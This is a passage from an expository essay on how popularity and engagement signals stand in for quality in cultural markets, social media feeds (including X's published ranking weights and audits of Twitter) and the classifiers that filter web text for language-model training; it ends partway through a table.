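The average quality of 2/3 without popularity follows from the second formula. Qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and better items get proportionally more choices, so the average is

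∫q² dq / ∫q dq = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

With popularity alone, it is only ∫q dq = 1/2.

Mixing in popularity can beat the 2/3 from choosing by quality alone because quality choices are not very selective. An item of quality 0.5 still gets half as many of them as a perfect item. Popularity choices can be much more selective, provided the ranking is roughly right.

If a ranking of 100 items matched their quality exactly, the average quality of a popularity choice at α = 1 would be about 0.81. With 40% popularity choices and 60% quality choices, the overall average would be about 0.72. This idealised calculation shows why the best result in the simulation came at β of about 0.4 and α = 1 rather than with popularity switched off.

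With a perfect ranking, α = 2 would be better still, because the average popularity choice would have a quality of about 0.97. But the ranking has to form while people are using it. In the simulations at α = 2, a few items took the lead before there had been enough quality choices to identify the best ones. Average quality stopped improving early, whereas at α = 1 it continued to rise.

Strong concentration can also mislead anyone who audits the ranking. Nematzadeh and colleagues found that the full popularity ranking often stayed close to the quality ranking when α was large. Most items never reached the top, so people chose them only for their quality, and they ended up correctly ordered among themselves. The few items at the top received most of the attention, and they could be there by luck. An overall correlation between popularity and quality would therefore look reassuring even if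 the items people actually saw were mediocre.

In *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022) model a market where popularity only determines a shortlist. Each user looks at K items, drawn with the same rank formula, and picks the best of them. The researchers ask how large K must be to guarantee that the popularity ranking eventually matches the quality ranking exactly.

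If the shortlist ignores popularity (α = 0), comparing two items is enough. If α is above 0 but no more than 1, which Gaeta and colleagues call the harmful regime, the number of items each user must compare (K) grows without limit as the catalogue grows. Above 1, in the benign regime, K stays bounded and is usually small. In their example of a streaming service with 100 films in a genre and α around 0.5, each user would have to compare at least nine films to guarantee that the best one came out on top.

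Mild popularity bias can be worse than strong bias. Suppose each user compares two films, and the second-best film has become more popular than the best. Under mild bias, the second-best film appears more often than the best, usually next to one of the many weaker films, and it wins those comparisons. The top two films rarely appear together, so the best has few chances to beat its rival. Under strong bias, they appear together often, and the best film overtakes the other. With no bias, both appear equally often, and the best film wins more of its comparisons.

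The drawback of strong bias is that the top film takes most of the market. Getting the right order also depends on users actually comparing films. If at least half of them just choose the most popular film, the others can't guarantee the right order, however carefully they choose. Even a tiny minority can make the order wrong when the others make little effort. For example, with 100 films, shortlists drawn at random and two films compared each time, the second-best film can stay in first place permanently if about one user in 5,000 always picks the current leader.

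The two models seem to disagree about α = 1, which gives the best average quality in one and falls in the harmful regime in the other. This is partly because they measure success differently. With ten films, K = 2 and α = 1, Gaeta and colleagues find four possible final rankings, which differ only in the order of the top three. A mistake in that order matters a lot to the maker of the best film but hardly changes the average quality of what people watch.

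They also reach different conclusions about strong popularity bias, because their users use the ranking differently. Nematzadeh's users who choose by popularity take an item without judging it, while Gaeta's users judge every item on their shortlist. Popularity therefore seems safer for choosing which items people consider than for replacing their judgment of those items. Gaeta and colleagues also found that markets were much harder to stabilise when groups of users had very different tastes.

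Other simulations broadly agree. In *Stability and Efficiency of Personalised Cultural Markets* (2023), ranking by popularity was more efficient than ranking at random once there were enough users, though less efficient than ranking by true quality, and its results varied more from run to run. *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (2026) models competing channels on a social platform. Better channels were usually more popular when quality strongly influenced attention, but a weaker channel could become highly popular through an early advantage when social influence and popularity feedback dominated.

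### Search engines, dating apps and videos

Web search was one of the first consumer products to rely on this kind of signal. Google's PageRank algorithm treats a link to a page as a vote for it, and gives more weight to links from pages that have many votes themselves. This made clever use of judgements people had already made for their own reasons. But people often find the pages they link to through a search engine, so a high rank can bring in more links. Older pages have also had more time to collect links.

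Nematzadeh and colleagues mention earlier research in which the variety of people's searches softened this effect. Popularity is less of a barrier when pages are ranked in many small lists instead of one large one, so a page that would never come first for "cameras" may still come first for a question about one unusual lens.

Zhang, Medo and colleagues (2018), in *The long-term impact of ranking algorithms in growing networks*, simulated a growing network in which new pages choose their links partly by quality and partly from a ranking. They compared a simple count of incoming links with a score that corrects for age:

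age-corrected score = (page's links − average for pages of similar age) / standard deviation for those pages

For instance, an old page with 200 links scores 0.5 if pages of its age average 180 with a standard deviation of 40. A new page with 30 links scores 4 if its contemporaries average 10 with a standard deviation of 5. The corrected score therefore ranks the new page higher, even though it has far fewer links. In the simulations, the correction brought popularity closer to quality and spread links more evenly. When simulated users looked only at the very top of the list, even a random ranking produced a closer match between popularity and quality than ranking by plain link counts. But a search engine could hardly adopt a random ranking, because it would not help people find good pages.

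Dating apps can use popularity to rate people. The business magazine Fast Company reported in 2016 that Tinder gave its users an internal desirability score. The score depended on how other users swiped on them, and a like from someone with a high score counted for more, much as a win against a strong opponent does in chess ratings. Tinder said in 2019 that it no longer relied on this score.

A score based on the proportion of viewers who like a profile is less vulnerable to feedback than a plain count, since extra views don't automatically raise it. But if a dating app uses the score to decide who sees the profile, the score also influences who rates the profile next. And appeal to the average user is a poor measure of what most people want from the app, which is someone compatible who likes them back.

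*Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* (Celdir, Cho and Hwang, 2024) found that a large dating platform's algorithm recommended popular users more often than less popular ones. A million people can play the same song, but a person with a thousand messages can't answer most of them, so recommending that person to still more users may produce plenty of likes and few conversations.

Video platforms add another difficulty because creators can ask viewers for the signals the platform counts. In June 2026, researchers at the Chinese video platform Bilibili released a set of 1,485 videos with quality ratings from ten professional content experts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Aware Assessment of Social Textual Engagement and Resonance*, say they wanted to measure a video's value separately from its view count. The experts rated about 28% of the videos good or excellent, 39%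 average and 34% poor.

Li and colleagues describe two popular videos that the experts considered poor. One offered to give away an art book only if the video received at least 80 likes and 10 comments. The other was a sleep-aid livestream with suggestive content. Both had enthusiastic comments. The researchers don't report how often popular videos received low ratings from the experts.

They also report that positive comments correlated strongly with the experts' judgements. But the experts saw high-engagement comments and were told to use them as additional evidence of whether a video had moved its audience, so the rating procedure itself produced some of the correlation. A fairer test would have a second group of experts rate the same videos without the comments.

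The same problem affects the model that Li and colleagues trained to rate new videos. It predicts how various viewers would comment and then rates the video's quality, and its training rewards comments that resemble real ones. About 60% of the videos it labelled high-quality had good or excellent expert ratings, roughly twice the proportion in the whole set. This makes it useful, but it could still overrate a video like the giveaway, because correctly predicting the comments would mean predicting a lot of enthusiasm.

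### Weakening the loop

Hiding the counts is the simplest way to make people judge for themselves, but it does little if the app still sorts by popularity. Nematzadeh and colleagues cite research showing that a ranking biased by popularity can reinforce early luck even when users see no explicit social signal. Music Lab's second experiment can't separate the effect of visible counts from the effect of sorting, because the worlds had both and the independent group had neither.

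Hiding counts also removes information that people may find useful. In the second Music Lab experiment, people who could see counts downloaded 40% of the songs they played, compared with 38% in the independent group. In the third, the figures were 19% and 14%. The counts may have led people to songs they liked, or made them more willing to like whatever they played. The difference in the second experiment is small, so those listeners would have lost little if the counts had been hidden.

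Visible counts can also change what people create. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), 1,008 participants took turns looking at a collection of images and adding their own drawings. When participants could see how often others had copied each image, the collections became less diverse and changed more slowly, and the images were at first less attractive and creative. The loss of quality might reverse in the long run, possibly because popularity helps preserve good innovations once they appear.

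Another remedy is to show some items regardless of their popularity. This gives new items a chance and the platform cleaner data, because under random exposure an item's past success doesn't affect how many people see it. A platform could copy Music Lab's independent group by showing a small share of users lists in random order without counts. It could then compare the main ranking with these users' choices, which would reflect the items' appeal, though not their quality in any deeper sense.

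Random exposure doesn't reliably improve the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues put randomly chosen pages in five of the top ten places of their age-corrected ranking, links became more evenly spread, but the match between popularity and quality improved only slightly or got worse, depending on the settings. A random page is usually ordinary, and putting it near the top earns it links it would not otherwise have received.

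A smaller boost at the start may be enough to attract further support. Van de Rijt describes a field experiment in which he and his colleagues donated to Kickstarter crowdfunding projects that had no donations yet. Projects given four donations went on to attract about eight times as many further donations as those given none, but only about twice as many as those given one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first donation therefore seems to matter most. The donations did not noticeably change how many projects reached their funding goal, so early help may get an item noticed without determining whether it eventually succeeds.

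In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) propose a more targeted kind of exploration, in which a platform recommends a risky item beside a popular one. In their model, the platform shows each user two items per visit, and the user picks one or neither. Every user gets a base value of 1 from popular items. A small fraction p of users love niche items and value them at (1 − p)/p, while everyone else values them at −1. If p is 1%, a fan values a niche item at 99. Niche items have an average value of 0 across all users, so popular items look better on any overall measure.

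If fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing niche items at all. With two popular items on offer, users already pick something on about 84% of visits. Finding a fan can raise that person's figure to nearly 100%, but when only one user in 100 is a fan, this adds less than 0.2 percentage points overall. Engagement counts a choice worth 99 the same as a choice worth 1. (The next section discusses what clicks and viewing time leave out.)

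Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing everybody one popular and one niche item. It watches what each person chooses, and switches to two popular items once that person looks less likely than average to be a fan. The results depend on how much the platform values future visits. The discount factor δ is the weight it gives to each visit relative to the one before:

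| Discount factor δ | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform loses almost nothing, because it needs only a limited number of visits to learn who the fans are, and everybody else can choose the popular item in the meantime. The gain of about 54% follows from the model's assumptions. With only popular items, the average value per visit is ln(1 + 2e), or about 1.86. Fans are a fraction p of users and each gains roughly 1/p, so their gains add about 1 to the average however rare they are.

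These figures come from a model, and the study did not confirm them on any platform. They depend on a few people getting enormous value from something that most people dislike. When p is 1%, one user in 100 gets almost all the benefit, and the other 99 get slightly worse recommendations while the platform identifies that user. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the platform knew none of these values in advance and niche tastes varied more gradually. Showing a mixture at first still gave users substantially more value in many settings, with little loss of engagement.

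## Engagement as a measure of what users value

A social media feed ranks posts by what a particular user will probably do next, such as like, reply or keep watching, whereas a popularity count records what everybody did. Even this personal ranking reflects what the user values only if people engage more with the things they value more.

Platforms need a measurable goal because they have so many posts to choose from. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, people write about 400 million posts a day on X (formerly Twitter), and each user reads only a few hundred. To decide which of two posts to show a given person at a given moment, a platform needs something more specific than the broad aim of keeping users entertained, such as a prediction of what that person will click on.

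### From predicted behaviour to a ranked feed

In August 2026, X published its ranking system in unusual detail. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the company released the code that ranks and filters its main "For You" feed, including the weights. It did not release the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces what happens when a user opens the app. The system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model predicts about sixty things the user might do, from liking it to reporting it. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

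score = Σₖ wₖ × P(this user does k with this post)

It then makes some adjustments, sorts the posts by score, selects 50 and shows about 35. Other large platforms use the same general formula with different behaviours and weights. These were some of X's weights in August, most of which also appear in Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*:

| Predicted behaviour | Weight |
|---|---|
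| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the post's link | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43 |
| Mute the author | −59 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Suppose the candidates for one user include a clear explanation of a new tax and an insulting remark about the people who support it. With X's weights and some invented probabilities, the scores might be:

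| | Explanation | Adds to score | Insult | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 0.5% | 0.025 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Copy link | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| "Not interested" | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Report | 0% | 0 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Total | | 0.072 | | 0.141 |

The insult scores about twice as high, although the user is five times less likely to like it and twice as likely to reject it. But if the chance of a "not interested" response to the insult rose from 0.2% to 0.4%, its score would fall to 0.055 and the explanation would rank first.

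The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of past actions. Many users divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, which *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calls a myth. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability would hardly affect the score without a very large weight. The weights therefore reflect how common each behaviour is as well as how much X cares about it, so they can't be read as a direct measure of what X values.

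The system then adjusts the summed scores. Posts from strangers keep 75% of their score. If one author has several posts among the candidates, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. The system can also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, a modest version of the random exposure discussed in the previous section.

X changes the weights often. By early December 2026, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had fallen to −55.72, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Even if a model predicted every reply perfectly, X's staff would still have to decide how much weight to give a reply.

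### Why a longer session need not mean a happier user

The same behaviour can have different causes. Somebody may watch a repair video for ten minutes because it is good, or because confusing instructions make them keep rewinding. Somebody may open an app out of habit. A share can express hostility. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that people are substantially more likely to share posts about their political opponents.

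In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that engagement can mislead a platform about what its users value even if the platform only wants to make them happy and has no interest in advertising revenue. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

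In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, which happens with probability p, the user moves on to the next item without thinking about it. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. Every item also costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time. On average, this gives

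items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = v/(1 − q) − W × (items viewed)

The first term in the number of items is what the reflective side wanted. The second is what the user watches after that, because the impulsive side keeps going. With v = 2 and W = 1:

| Wants to continue (q) | Impulsive pull (p) | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
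| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The last two users have almost the same session length, but one gets twenty times as much from the session. A platform that measures only viewing can't tell them apart. In its tests, a new feature that raised viewing from 10 items to 19 would look nearly as successful as one that raised it to 20, though the first made the user much worse off.

The model also explains why heavy users sometimes quit altogether. At p = 0.95, the user would view 29 items and suffer a net loss of 9 units of value. The user's reflective side, which decides whether to open the app, foresees this loss and keeps the user away. As p rises, engagement climbs steadily and then drops to zero.

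In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions do mean happier users if a platform's changes mostly affect q, as when it finds better articles. The effect of a feature such as autoplay therefore depends on what it plays.

The model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the user's real ones, which is disputable. People who say they want more documentaries and then watch comedies may be describing the person they would like to be. But the argument requires only that people sometimes regret what they watched.

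### How YouTube and Facebook changed what they count

The earliest recommender systems asked people for their opinions. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop, describes GroupLens, a 1990s system in which readers of the Usenet discussion forums rated posts with a single keystroke. Getting people to rate everything they read proved hard, so developers began to use clicks and purchases instead. An early news recommender might treat a click on a headline as a sign that the user found the article valuable. Clickbait exploits this by drawing clicks to articles that users don't find valuable.

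YouTube met this problem with misleading titles and thumbnails, which attract clicks whether or not the video is good. In 2012 it began to favour watch time over clicks in its recommendations. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube accepted the loss because it thought watch time was better evidence of value. But a viewer may sit through a long video and wish they hadn't, so YouTube began to ask some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts watch time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five. Most people never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given.

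In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of just relevant content, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, the company measured these interactions by giving a like one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. This scoring was reasonable for friends discussing a wedding photo, but strangers arguing about immigration also write substantial comments, and Facebook's own researchers soon warned that the change was rewarding outrage.

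The emoji reactions included an angry face, which for a time also counted for more than a like. Facebook reduced its weight to zero in 2020. The Washington Post later reported that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content after the change, and that their overall activity didn't fall.

Engagement still dominates ranking on the large platforms, although several now mix in other signals. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts are "worth your time", and YouTube asks about satisfaction. According to press reports from 2021, TikTok's system predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. X's current model bases its predictions on the last 128 posts a user engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*.

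### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how well an engagement-based feed served its users. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This reverse-chronological list shows what users would see from the accounts they follow without ranking.

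Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each. They judged the author's emotions and their own, whether the tweet was political, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The effects below are differences between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
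| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feeling about the political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed bell curves, an effect of +0.06 would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm was rated higher than a random chronological one about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, this would happen only about 45 times in 100. Twitter's experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so engagement and stated preferences gave opposite results for political tweets.

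These results suggest that engagement is a weak but not worthless proxy for what users value. The algorithm did slightly better overall than showing the latest tweets, and it made readers happier as well as angrier. But the improvement is very small for a system that predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, especially against a baseline as undemanding as recency.

The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet instead of scrolling past most of them. Their ratings of anger and hostility could reflect their own politics, although the language model GPT-4 gave similar results when it judged the same tweets. The audit also measured reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes in attitude. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant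 effect on how people felt about the other party.

The harm a weak proxy does may depend on how many posts compete for the same place. In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) simulated four kinds of platform, gave each post a quality between −1 and 1, and compared showing the newest posts first with ranking by accumulated engagement. In a network like Twitter's, where posts travel between followers, engagement ranking raised the average quality of what users saw from 0.42 to 0.48. In one like TikTok's, where any post can reach anybody, it lowered average quality from 0.38 to 0.03. The top-ranked posts there were mostly early ones, and their average quality varied from −0.24 to 0.44 between runs. The simulated ranking wasn't personalised, so it represents real feeds only loosely.

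### Replies to posts that people dislike

The weight on replies may explain part of the audit's result. In 2023, Twitter published weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. A predicted reply therefore counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Replies are a weaker sign of agreement than likes, because people often reply to things they disagree with.

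In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern among 715 American X users in autumn 2024. Participants said how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed, and the researchers checked which of those posts the algorithm was more likely to show. They correlated each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

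The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified did not, at −0.15. The participants' own behaviour offers a clue:

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
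| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People's likes and reposts match their values much more closely than their replies do. If a user replies to a post to argue with it, the system may predict that the user will reply to similar posts and show more of those posts, which gives the user more to argue with. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this loop affects Democrats more because X has more posts expressing values they reject.

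The evidence for the loop itself is limited. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, and the labelled data covered just 961 actions by 149 people. The study was observational, so it can't show that replies caused the mismatch. In a repeat of the study, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans (0.04) but still clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20).

However, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has supported the explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as calling the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts designed to make people angry. X responded by giving predicted replies more weight on original posts when the poster and the reader follow each other. Bier described this as a 15-fold boost, but the published code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, a fourfold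 increase. He also said the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no measurements.

### Producers who aim at the metric

A feed's weights also influence what people post, as with the Bilibili giveaway in the previous section. After Facebook's 2018 change, political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed their messages to suit it. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, according to internal documents reported by The Wall Street Journal. This is the adversarial failure described earlier, but without any need for deception, because the party only had to notice which posts did well.

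Audits are harder to interpret when people adapt their posts to the algorithm. If politicians write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them, those posts also appear in a reverse-chronological feed. Milli and colleagues note that comparing that feed with the algorithmic one would understate the algorithm's full effect.

Faster production makes the problem worse. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) discusses the explainer videos that people began to generate in large numbers with language models in September 2026. Zou's team used to spend five days on a five-minute science video and can now make three to five a day. Many platforms test a new video on a small group, perhaps 100 people, and show it to a larger group if it does well. Producers who know this can concentrate on the cover and the first three seconds, which largely determine how the test goes.

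In Zou and Xu's toy model, 5% of new videos are good, and videos must pass three rounds of testing. If the number of videos triples and the extra ones are ordinary, nearly everything that reaches the top is still good. If the extra ones are made to just pass the tests, only about 7% of the top videos are good. The parameters are illustrative, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between them. Many mediocre videos are much easier to filter out than a smaller number made to pass the filter.

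Platforms can respond by not counting engagement that people have solicited. X now labels posts that seem to push people to reply, share or click. According to its published description, predicted replies to a post with the reply label don't count towards the post's rank. Mick, who reads each release of the code, could not confirm that this was already in force in early December, because one switch is missing from the public version.

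### Asking users what they want

When users' behaviour is ambiguous, a platform can ask them what they want. Milli and colleagues used participants' survey answers to build a third feed for each of them. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them. The feed contained the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets the user had rated, with ties broken at random.

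A feed based on what readers said they wanted contained less anger, partisanship and out-group hostility than Twitter's feed, and readers felt happier. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Such a feed could therefore be more pleasant but also more one-sided.

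This drawback may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility, hostility fell sharply and users saw no more of their own side than before. The scale had only three values, so ties were common and the tiebreak had a lot of influence. The test also used very few tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

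A platform would have a harder task than the researchers, because it would have to predict the answers. Users click constantly but rarely answer surveys. Frequent surveys make people less willing to respond, and those who do may not be representative. Buttons such as "show less" also seem to get little use. At the 2020 workshop, people who ran recommender systems said that only one or two percent of users ever adjusted a control. Partnership on AI suggests paying a panel of users to answer regularly, which would also show how their opinions change as the feed adapts to them.

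Even so, surveys have proved useful in practice. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies already predict survey answers and use them in ranking, and that doing so can improve user retention. This weakens the usual objection that platforms must choose between satisfying users and keeping them. Where satisfaction and engagement conflict, platforms still have an incentive to favour engagement, since more time on the site means more advertising.

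Asking people what they value still requires judgement. Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose more than what they say, because answers may not predict behaviour and may reflect what respondents think they ought to say. Predicted survey answers are also a proxy, and a producer could learn to make posts that people rate highly but gain nothing from.

### Approval from opposed groups

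A different remedy is to reward posts that people on both sides of a political divide approve of. The best-known example is Community Notes, in which users of X write and rate short corrections to misleading posts. The system shows notes that raters who usually disagree with each other find helpful, rather than the notes with the most positive ratings.

It fits this formula to the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + hᵤ + hₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

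Here μ is the average rating and hᵤ measures how generous the rater is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the program works out from who agrees with whom, so raters don't have to state their politics. The remaining term, hₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for these factors. The fitting procedure penalises large values of hₙ more heavily than large values of fₙ, so it attributes approval to a shared viewpoint wherever it can. Broadly, X shows a note if hₙ is at least 0.40.

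Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes, with viewpoints of +1 and −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let μ + hᵤ be 0.2 for everyone and ignore the penalties:

| | Left finds it helpful | Right finds it helpful | Overall approval | hₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.3 |
| Broadly accepted note | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 |

A simple vote would favour the partisan note, because most raters lean left. The formula attributes the partisan note's ratings to viewpoint (fₙ = 0.4) and gives it a lower hₙ, so only the broadly accepted note appears.

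This makes it harder for a large group to win by numbers alone, but most proposed notes never reach the threshold, and on bitterly disputed subjects an accurate note may fail because one side rejects it. Agreement between opponents is also only a proxy for accuracy, since both sides can be wrong. Success with notes doesn't show that the method would work for a whole feed. Raters judge a note's helpfulness deliberately, whereas a feed would probably have to rely on likes, and people on all sides can like a picture of a puppy even if it isn't what any of them most wanted to see.

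### Field experiments on X

Two recent experiments changed people's real feeds. In the first, published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Some saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and others saw more. Feelings toward the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale among people who saw fewer of these posts, and cooled by about the same amount among those who saw more. Milli and colleagues note that moving hostile posts down didn't reduce how much people liked and shared posts. A platform could apparently make this change without losing much of the engagement it measures, though the effect on users was small.

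In the second experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm became more engaged, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable opposite effect. A likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed.

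## Text filters that define quality as resemblance to chosen sources

Language models learn mostly from web pages, and before training, developers discard most of the pages they collect. They must choose among billions of pages and, unlike a social media company with its posts, have no record of how people reacted to most of them. Many developers instead score each page by how much it resembles text they already trust, such as Wikipedia.

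### Why developers filter the web

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual raw material, Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied websites since 2007. It holds petabytes of data, much of it menus, gibberish and repeated text. Training on such text makes a model worse, possibly because hardly anybody wants a model to write that way. But a developer who discards too much may not have enough left to train a general-purpose model.

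Simple rules remove the worst web text. Penedo and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face dropped adult sites, pages that weren't in English, and pages where very few lines ended in punctuation. After also removing duplicates, they released the remaining 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as a dataset called FineWeb. Rules like these can remove a page of cookie notices, but they can't separate good essays from dull ones, so developers use filters that learn from examples.

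### From Reddit upvotes to resemblance

OpenAI used a popularity signal to choose the web pages for GPT-2, which it released in 2019. A page qualified if it was linked from a Reddit post with at least three upvotes, Reddit's version of likes. For GPT-3, OpenAI also wanted text from Common Crawl, where most pages have no upvotes, so it trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled the Reddit-approved ones, Wikipedia or books. A page that nobody had posted on Reddit could now pass the filter if it resembled pages that Reddit users had upvoted. Tinder made a similar change when it moved from counting likes to predicting them.

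The upvote rule had already narrowed the reference set. Gururangan and colleagues examined an open copy of the GPT-2 data and found that 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post supplied the most. Reddit's users were mostly male, younger and liberal-leaning, so the classifier judged other people's writing by a standard that their tastes had shaped.

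*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a filter works. The developer takes equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the web, using the first group as positive examples and the second as negative ones. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a simple classifier learns to predict which group a document came from. The classifier then gives every web page a score between 0 and 1, and the developer keeps the pages above a threshold, such as the top 10%. The negative examples are ordinary web pages that nobody has judged to be bad, and some may be excellent.

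A perfect classifier would give a page x the score

score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is how common such a page is in the reference set and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web. With some invented figures:

| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of web | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry article | 1% | 0.01% | 0.99 |
| Sports report | 10% | 5% | 0.67 |
| Personal blog post | 2% | 8% | 0.20 |

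Sports reports are ten times as common in this reference set as chemistry articles, but they score lower because they are also common on the web. The filter gives higher scores to text that makes up a larger share of the reference set than of the web, even if that text is not typical of the set. The blog post therefore scores badly even though the developer's trusted sources include some blog posts.

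GPT-3's developers sampled pages at random, favouring high scores but letting some low-scoring pages through, rather than applying a strict threshold. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) explains that this kind of sampling is meant to limit the effect of the classifier's biases.

### The school newspaper study

OpenAI did not release its filter, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. Their positive examples came in equal parts from Wikipedia, a large collection of books and the open copy of the Reddit-linked pages, and the negative examples from Common Crawl. The filter used only single words and pairs of words. It correctly classified 91.7% of the documents it hadn't been trained on. This shows that it could distinguish the reference sources from Common Crawl, but not that it could identify good writing.

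They then scored 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers were suitable because they cover similar topics and the researchers could look up each school's location. An interview in which a graduating student advised younger students to drink coffee and hand in their work scored 0.001, while a report on the football player Colin Kaepernick's Nike advertisement scored 0.99.

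To find out what the filter responded to, the researchers estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. They used 10,000 opinion pieces for the features of articles, and the average scores of 968 schools for the features of places:

| Difference | Change in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
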